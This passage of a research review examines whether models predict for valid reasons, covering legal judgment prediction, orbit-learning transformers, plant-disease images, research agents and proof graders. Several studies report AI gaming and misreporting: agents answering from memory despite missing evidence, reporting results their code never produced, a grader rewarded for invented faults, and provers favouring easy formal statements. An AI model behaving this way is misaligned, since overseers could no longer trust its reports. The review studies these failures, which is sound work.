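| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
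| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

Most of these differences come from the inadmissible cases, which the Court dismissed on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether there had been a violation. The dataset labels them "no violation" anyway. Their facts sections usually begin by naming the applicant and the applicant's lawyer. In the other cases, that information is in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out, so the facts start at a higher paragraph number.

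An ordinary model trained on this data had an F1 score of 81.2 out of 100. When the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the score fell to 51.2, which is close to guessing. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the numbers were not necessary for a high score. Inserting the word "represented" into a case with a violation could also reverse a model's prediction.

To find other suspicious words, they trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. An expert on the Court then labelled each removed word as relevant or irrelevant. This took much less of the expert's time than marking up cases would have.

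The next step was adversarial training. Helper networks try to work out the accused state, the length of the text and the presence of the listed words from the model's internal activity. The model learns to predict the outcome while making the helpers fail, by minimizing

prediction error − Σ λₖ × (error of helper k)

To measure agreement with the experts, the team took the paragraphs with the highest attributions in each case, as many as the expert had marked, and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. In the table, "adversarial" means training with all the helpers and without paragraph numbers.

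| Task | Match: random choice | Match: ordinary | Match: adversarial | F1: ordinary | F1: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 68.2 | 69.3 |

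The ordinary models matched the expert barely better than a random choice of paragraphs. Adversarial training improved the match on every task while reducing accuracy only slightly, but more than half of the top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. The match figures have standard errors of about three points because experts had annotated so few cases. In the last two tasks, the expert had marked facts that supported the applicant's allegations, and those facts are an imperfect guide to why the Court found a violation.

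Some of the words that the models had to ignore may have been relevant, because the expert counted a word as relevant only if it could play a part in legal reasoning by itself. The words to ignore when predicting violated articles include "arrested" and "detained", although Article 5 of the Convention protects people from unlawful detention.

An earlier study, *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021), trained a model to choose about 30% of the paragraphs and predict the articles invoked from those alone. One regularization term required the chosen paragraphs to support better predictions than a random selection would. This model's choices matched the expert's 53.6% of the time, compared with 35.1% for random choices, and its F1 score was only about one point below that of a model that used every paragraph.

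But the paragraphs the model rejected also gave clues to the answer. Given only those, the model had an F1 score of 55.9, compared with 70.5 for the chosen paragraphs and 30.8 for a random classifier. The expert also noticed that the models treated any mention of a medical examination as a sign of torture or ill-treatment, even when there was no concrete evidence of either.

### Do models follow precedent?

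Lawyers and judges also justify decisions by citing earlier ones. A judge applies a precedent by reaching the same outcome for similar reasons, or distinguishes it by explaining why different facts lead to a different outcome. Valvoda and Cotterell tested whether models rely on the same past cases as the Court.

A model of this kind knows only the past cases in its training data. Removing each of the roughly 8,000 training cases in turn and retraining would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the effect with influence functions. The influence of a past case z on a new case z′ is

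−∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a case with respect to the model's weights, and H describes how quickly the gradient of the overall training loss changes as the weights change. The result estimates how the model's error on the new case would change if the past case counted slightly more in training.

They then calculated the rank correlation between these influence scores and the actual precedents. They counted as precedents either the cases the judge cited or all past cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles. The simple design in the table predicts only whether the state violated each article. The joint design also separates articles the applicant invoked without success from those nobody invoked. LEGAL-BERT is a version of BERT trained on legal texts.

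| Model | F1 | Overall correlation with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 |

The most accurate model had a lower correlation than the least accurate one, so a higher F1 score did not guarantee closer alignment with precedent. But within each of the two designs, the more accurate of the two models had a slightly higher correlation. The finding therefore depends on a difference between the designs and doesn't show that accuracy and alignment generally conflict.

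The correlations mostly reflect the broader definition of precedent. For applied precedents in which the Court had found a violation, the correlation reached 0.180 under the broad definition but never exceeded 0.013 for cases that the judge had cited. The second figure is not as poor as it looks, because there were only 2,012 such citations, compared with 643,377 matches under the broad definition. If each past case simply counts as cited or not, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation below about 0.1.

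The models also did poorly on distinguished precedents, with correlations that were slightly negative for the simple models and at most 0.020 for the joint ones. They seem to have learned that cases about the same article tend to end the same way, without learning what makes the exceptions different.

### A causal method without a legal expert

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tried to remove irrelevant information automatically. Their example is a robber's gender or age, which should not affect the judgment in a criminal case, but they tested their methods on the European Court's cases and on a collection of contract clauses. A language tool extracts statements of who did what to whom. The method that worked better on the Court's cases then scales down the model's attention scores, which determine how much one word affects the processing of another, for pairs of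 words outside those statements. This raised the F1 score for predicting violated articles from 66.0 to 68.5.

The evidence that the method improved the model's reasons is weaker. The team masked punctuation, words like "the" and "a", and other words that should rarely matter, and counted how often the prediction changed. They write that at least 14.4% of LEGAL-BERT's judgments changed, but their detailed results for violated articles show changes of only 0.17% to 0.34%, which their method could hardly improve on. They also didn't test whether changing legally decisive facts altered the prediction, as it should.

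The tool recognizes grammar but not law, so it can't tell that a clear statement about who did what, such as "The applicant was born in 1984", supports no allegation. A causal method also can't determine which causes of past judgments are legitimate justifications, so a legal expert still has to decide that.

### Rewarding legal reasoning in language models

Language models can write out a legal argument, which developers can score during training. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from Chinese law exams. It first imitated reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that another model had screened. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

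R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. A language model grades the legal validity of the reasoning from 0 to 2 points. It is instructed to look for a general rule, the relevant fact and a conclusion that follows from them, with proper citations. A correct answer can earn 1.0 even if its reasoning gets no points for validity, while a wrong answer with full points for validity earns 0.3. The grading model also compares the reasoning with the standard answer, so the validity score partly rewards the same thing as the accuracy score.

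Average accuracy on three legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after imitation and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. It reached 53.2% when other models reviewed and revised the answers. Adding the validity reward made training faster and the answers more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not evaluate the step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown whether the reward made the reasoning more valid.

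*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, September 2026) scores legal reasoning much more thoroughly. Legal experts helped define three kinds of quality. The style score compares the writing with real Chinese judgments. The element score covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. The chain score covers whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of redundancy. The team scored answers from five models, used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and trained a separate reward model on the pairs for each kind of quality.

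They then used these reward models to train Qwen3-8B. The first column of results below comes from training with the element reward and averages five tasks, such as predicting the charge or the length of the sentence. The other two columns come from training with the chain reward and give a language model's ratings of the reasoning in 1,000 Chinese tort cases, overall and for the choice of statute.

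| Training | Legal answers | Reasoning overall | Choice of statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 53.6 | 42.1 |
| Imitation | 60.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 60.9 | 55.3 | 37.9 |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 66.7 | 56.4 | 39.6 |

The element reward clearly produced better answers. The chain reward raised the reasoning score by only 0.4 points over imitation, and the trained model was worse at choosing the statute than it had been before training. The researchers emphasize that the learned reward did better than the outcome reward, but the outcome reward had slightly lowered the reasoning score.

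This may be because the chain score partly measures form. When a task prescribes the reasoning steps, a program checks that they are all there and in the right order. "Correctness" then means that each step serves an appropriate function, so an argument could cite the wrong statute at the right point and still score well. The chain reward model also had little advantage over a general-purpose one. When each picked the best of five answers, the chain reward model's picks scored 50.5 and the general-purpose model's scored 50.2.

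A more direct approach is to reward a model for rejecting wrong answers for the right reasons. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) did this with the US law school admission test, which has official explanations for all five options in each question. Written reasoning earns one point for judging an option correctly and another for giving the same underlying reason as the official explanation. Ku trained a small model to predict these scores and used it to choose among five attempts at each question. Accuracy on 77 new questions rose from 51.9% for a single attempt to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote. The pilot was small, and the test requires logical reasoning but no knowledge of law.

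### When lawyers disagree about the reasons

All the match figures above compare a model with one expert per case, but another expert might have marked different paragraphs. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) had two specialists in human rights law mark the relevant facts in 50 of the European Court's cases, and they agreed only weakly. In one case, they predicted the same outcome but agreed relatively little about which facts supported it. In another, they largely agreed about the relevant facts but predicted different outcomes. The study attributes most of the disagreement to missing legal context.

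Disagreement between experts changes what a match of 46% means. Suppose a case has ten paragraphs and two experts each mark four, with two in common. A model that chose the same paragraphs as the second expert would score 50% against the first, while picking four at random would score 40% on average. T.Y.S.S and colleagues note that the agreement between experts is a natural upper limit for a model, and that nobody had measured it for their task. A low score against one expert therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on irrelevant facts or follows a different but reasonable reading of the case.

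Training against a single reference rationale is even riskier, because it penalizes the model for using facts that another competent lawyer would rely on. Developers could instead collect rationales from several experts and penalize only the features that all of them reject, such as paragraph numbers. Experts may disagree about which features to reject, but probably less often than about which facts are decisive.

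Developers can also ask experts to judge a model's rationale directly instead of comparing it with the experts' own. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), one expert read the facts of a case, knowing that the Court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert judged whether those passages supported the outcome and were enough to establish it, and also assessed passages chosen by two automatic tools. This approach allows for more than one good rationale. It suits the law better than counting matches, since Chalkidis and colleagues' expert found that part of a marked set could sometimes justify an allegation by itself. The experts in the 2026 study still disagreed with the tools' choices, so differences between lawyers don't explain every mismatch.

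The Court's own judgments can also serve as a reference, because they cite the paragraphs of fact the judges relied on. Chalkidis and colleagues collected these citations automatically and found that the citations omitted some facts the expert considered relevant and included others for technical reasons. Judges also disagree with each other, and Article 45 allows any judge who does not share the majority's view to publish a separate opinion. For someone who wants to predict or challenge a decision, the majority's reasons matter most, even if a dissenting judge or an outside expert has a better argument.

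## Scientific laws and mathematical proofs

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravity also gives the force on the planet. A model could learn to predict orbits as well as Kepler did and still be unable to work out that force.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). To test whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it briefly on new tasks and studied how it generalized, a method they call an inductive bias probe.

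The probe is easiest to explain with the board game Othello, which the researchers also tested. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labeled games in progress, and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that have reached the same board, and often different labels to games that have reached different boards.

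For the planets, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities take the place of the board. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states. The team also trained it to predict the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance r. A simple method using the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct formula all five times.

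The Othello results suggest that networks instead learn what they need to predict the next move, which was all the original training required. When the team trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right.

However, the Othello results also cast some doubt on the probe, because it evidently missed something useful that a transformer had learned from Othello games. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training had taught the network nothing about the board. But the trained network reached 95.6% accuracy when it learned to say which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

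Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, and asked for the other 440 values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the researchers hadn't told the models that the values were forces, so the models had to work that out too.

### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The network therefore had to learn from scratch that neighboring bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to work out the force.

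Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the networks more robust. They varied how many past positions each network could use, then tested how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
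| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

A standard approximation explains the top row. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The network has to supply the last term, which comes from gravity. Given 100 past positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

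The network that represented the force more precisely predicted less accurately, because the other network fitted an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would have picked Kepler's method over Newton's. The experiment covers only part of Newton's law, though, since every sun had the same mass. Liu and colleagues also chose to give the Newtonian network two past positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Someone searching for an unknown law would have to guess how much of the past the law depends on.

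Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, using a linear probe to read the force from its activity. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions of the force correlated at only 0.05. Fine-tuning on narrow data, in which every sun had the same mass, had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

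Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were poor at predicting a simulated supernova. No linear probe of the unchanged networks had a correlation above about 0.2 with the energy, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network the answer.

These replies show that a network trained only to predict orbits can contain information about the force. Like the probes of language models described earlier, they don't show that the network uses this information. Researchers could test this by changing the network's internal representation of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match. If fine-tuning destroys the information, a scientist who plans to fine-tune the network for a new task has a problem whether or not the original network used it.

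### Diseased leaves and cracks

Scientists can often recognize a wrong reason even when they have no equation for the right one. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut discs from the leaves and photographed the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. One network used ordinary color images and the other hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light.

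The hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy was 99%, which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing scores 50%. Heatmaps showed that the network identified infected samples from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that difference can't help farmers detect infection in plants that don't grow on agar.

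A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason and supplied masks that separated it from the leaf. The team then retrained the networks with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, applying it to a late layer instead of the input pixels. They had no images without the agar, so they created two more tests by replacing the background in the hyperspectral images with an average color.

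| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral images, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Color images, original background | 89% | 87% |

After the correction, the hyperspectral network scored four points lower on the familiar test, but 6 and 32 points higher when the background no longer helped. Its heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, and often the disease spots. With color images, no penalty setting fully removed the reliance on the background, probably because the leaf provides less information at those wavelengths.

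Schramowski and colleagues also tried correcting the data directly, using pictures of clothing with gray patches like those Ross and colleagues had added to digits. Adding one copy of each training image with the patch randomized raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Adding three copies raised it to 85%, the same as with the gradient penalty.

In engineering, a physical law can take the place of the expert's mask. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) trains a network to locate the tip of a crack from measurements of how the surface around it has moved. A known formula describes the stress near a crack tip. The method fits this formula to the measurements and combines the resulting stresses into one number at each point:

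σ = √(σ₁₁² + σ₂₂² − σ₁₁σ₂₂ + 3σ₁₂²)

Here σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ are the stresses along two perpendicular directions, and σ₁₂ is the shear stress. The map of σ is the target for the network's attributions. The network first trains without this target, so that it has meaningful attributions to correct when the target is added in a second phase.

The target shows how much each point should matter, which a mask does not, and a program can calculate it for every image. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, explanation guidance has moderately improved crack-tip detection and medical imaging but has lowered performance in some settings. The target also maps only where the stress is high, so a network could match it without calculating stress.

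### Research agents

AI research agents plan an analysis, write and run the code, and report a conclusion. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from a dataset. They then asked an agent which gene in the dataset identifies those cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still answered "PECAM1", and it received full marks on the benchmark.

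To separate analysis from recall, Zhang and Li edited the data files behind each question and ran the same agent on every version. Suppose the original data support answer A:

| Version of the data | Answer based on the data | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A |
| Rows reordered and samples renamed | A | A |
| Evidence removed | Another answer, or a warning that the data can't decide | A |
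| Evidence reversed to support B | B | A |

Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and switches to the opposite answer when the evidence is reversed. On 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names so that the agents could no longer rely on memory, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% on ten questions.

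The 41% is not the share of good scientific reasoning. A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells would have good grounds to distrust one dataset that suggested otherwise, but an agent that did the same would lose credit. The result does show that a high benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent analyzed the data. Zhang and Li also had to drop four of the 22 benchmark questions that the data could have settled, because the data did not support the official answers.

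They also point out that a judge who sees only one run cannot tell whether the answer depended on the data. Two agents could write identical analyses and reach the same answer, even if one would have given that answer whatever the data showed. This limits other evaluations from 2026, which score the record of an agent's work.

The largest of these is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown salts in a solution. A language model labeled each step by type, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or revising a belief, and marked which other steps it depended on.

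| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Collected evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks where the procedure was known in advance. Some of this may be harmless, since an expert following a routine procedure may not need to use every reading either. The 60% rate in tasks that required testing hypotheses is more worrying. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are no longer current, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labeling.

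*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 research tasks made from published papers. The agents received the background and the open question but not the findings. Seventy of the tasks had no target score, so for those the evaluation covered only whether the work was rigorous and consistent. Eight agents each attempted every task, and experts identified 45 kinds of failure in the 800 attempts, such as reporting a result that the agent's own code did not produce.

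Reading the agent's account is not enough to detect many of these failures. A judge that received only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that experts had marked, while a judge that could also inspect the code, logs and data files found 80.7%. These figures come from 50 attempts that the experts had also used to refine their categories, so agreement on new attempts may be lower.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reliably check their conclusions against their findings, and they attribute this to the models rather than the software that runs them. Their experiment can't establish the cause, because each model ran in only one software setup. Ríos-García and colleagues ran every model in two setups. The choice of setup explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model accounted for, while the AI model's reasoning ability, measured separately,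 explained 41.4%.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scores seven models on choosing a direction, carrying it out and responding to feedback. It uses no judges and calculates all three scores from test results recorded along the way. This makes the scores reproducible, but an agent that chose a good direction for a bad reason would still score well, because the scores depend only on results.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the process these agents use to reach their findings can't justify those findings. Other scientists can still justify a finding by repeating the experiment or testing its predictions. A mathematical result doesn't need an experiment, because its proof justifies it.

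### Training a proof grader and a prover together

A proof is good if every step is valid, even if it came in a dream. Unlike with a diagnosis, it doesn't matter whether the written argument is what led to the conclusion. But outcome supervision doesn't help train a model to write proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers had nearly reached the top score in contests with numerical answers by 2025. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and frequently accepted proofs with obvious errors. DeepSeek trained a model to score proofs, although it had avoided learned scorers when it trained R1 to solve mathematics problems.

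Mathematicians first graded a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then predict this score. If the mathematicians' score was s and the grader's was s′, the grader's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

This allowed the grader to be right for the wrong reasons, because it could get full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and listing made-up faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate.

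The prover has to write a proof and then grade it. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (rating of its own analysis)

The proof's score comes from the trained grader. The accuracy term uses the same formula as the grader's reward, and a badly formatted response earns nothing. If an honest analysis gets a rating of 1, the rewards are:

| Proof's score | Prover's own grade | Reward |
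|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault pays better still.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by having the grader analyze each new proof many times. A proof got a low score if enough analyses reported faults that further checks confirmed, and a score of 1 if the checks confirmed none. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders completely. It could reinforce the grader's blind spots, since it would label a flawed proof as correct if the grader always missed that type of error. Quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

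On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

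These expert grades are stronger evidence than the paper's comparison on 91 easier problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained grader scored the answers in that comparison, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to get high scores from it.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A grader that reads a proof in ordinary language can overlook a gap, even after many readings. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every inference against fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof and the author has added no assumptions, the theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. This holds whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a blind search through millions of possibilities.

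The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not be the one that people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes:

for every even n > 2, there are natural numbers p and q with n = p + q

The condition that p and q are prime is missing, so Lean would accept the proof "take p = 0 and q = n", which is valid but proves nothing about primes. Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. Anything follows from the assumption that x is a real number with x² < 0, because no such number exists. Other mistakes come from conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning.

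Someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof. The reading matters most when a model writes the statement as well as the proof, because rewarding the model for accepted proofs also rewards it for writing statements that are easy to prove.

A proof can also pass Lean's check without explaining anything. In the logic experiments described earlier, many of the accepted Lean proofs were a single general-purpose command that had little to do with the model's explanation. Such a proof establishes the theorem, but it is no reason to trust the explanation or the model's next unchecked answer.

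The first 100 odd numbers add up to 100². A program can prove this by adding 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 and getting 10,000. Another proof starts with a single dot and adds L-shaped borders of 3 dots, 5 dots, 7 dots and so on, each of which turns a square into the next larger square. This proof also shows why the sum is a square and why the same is true for any number of terms. Lean would accept a formal version of either proof.
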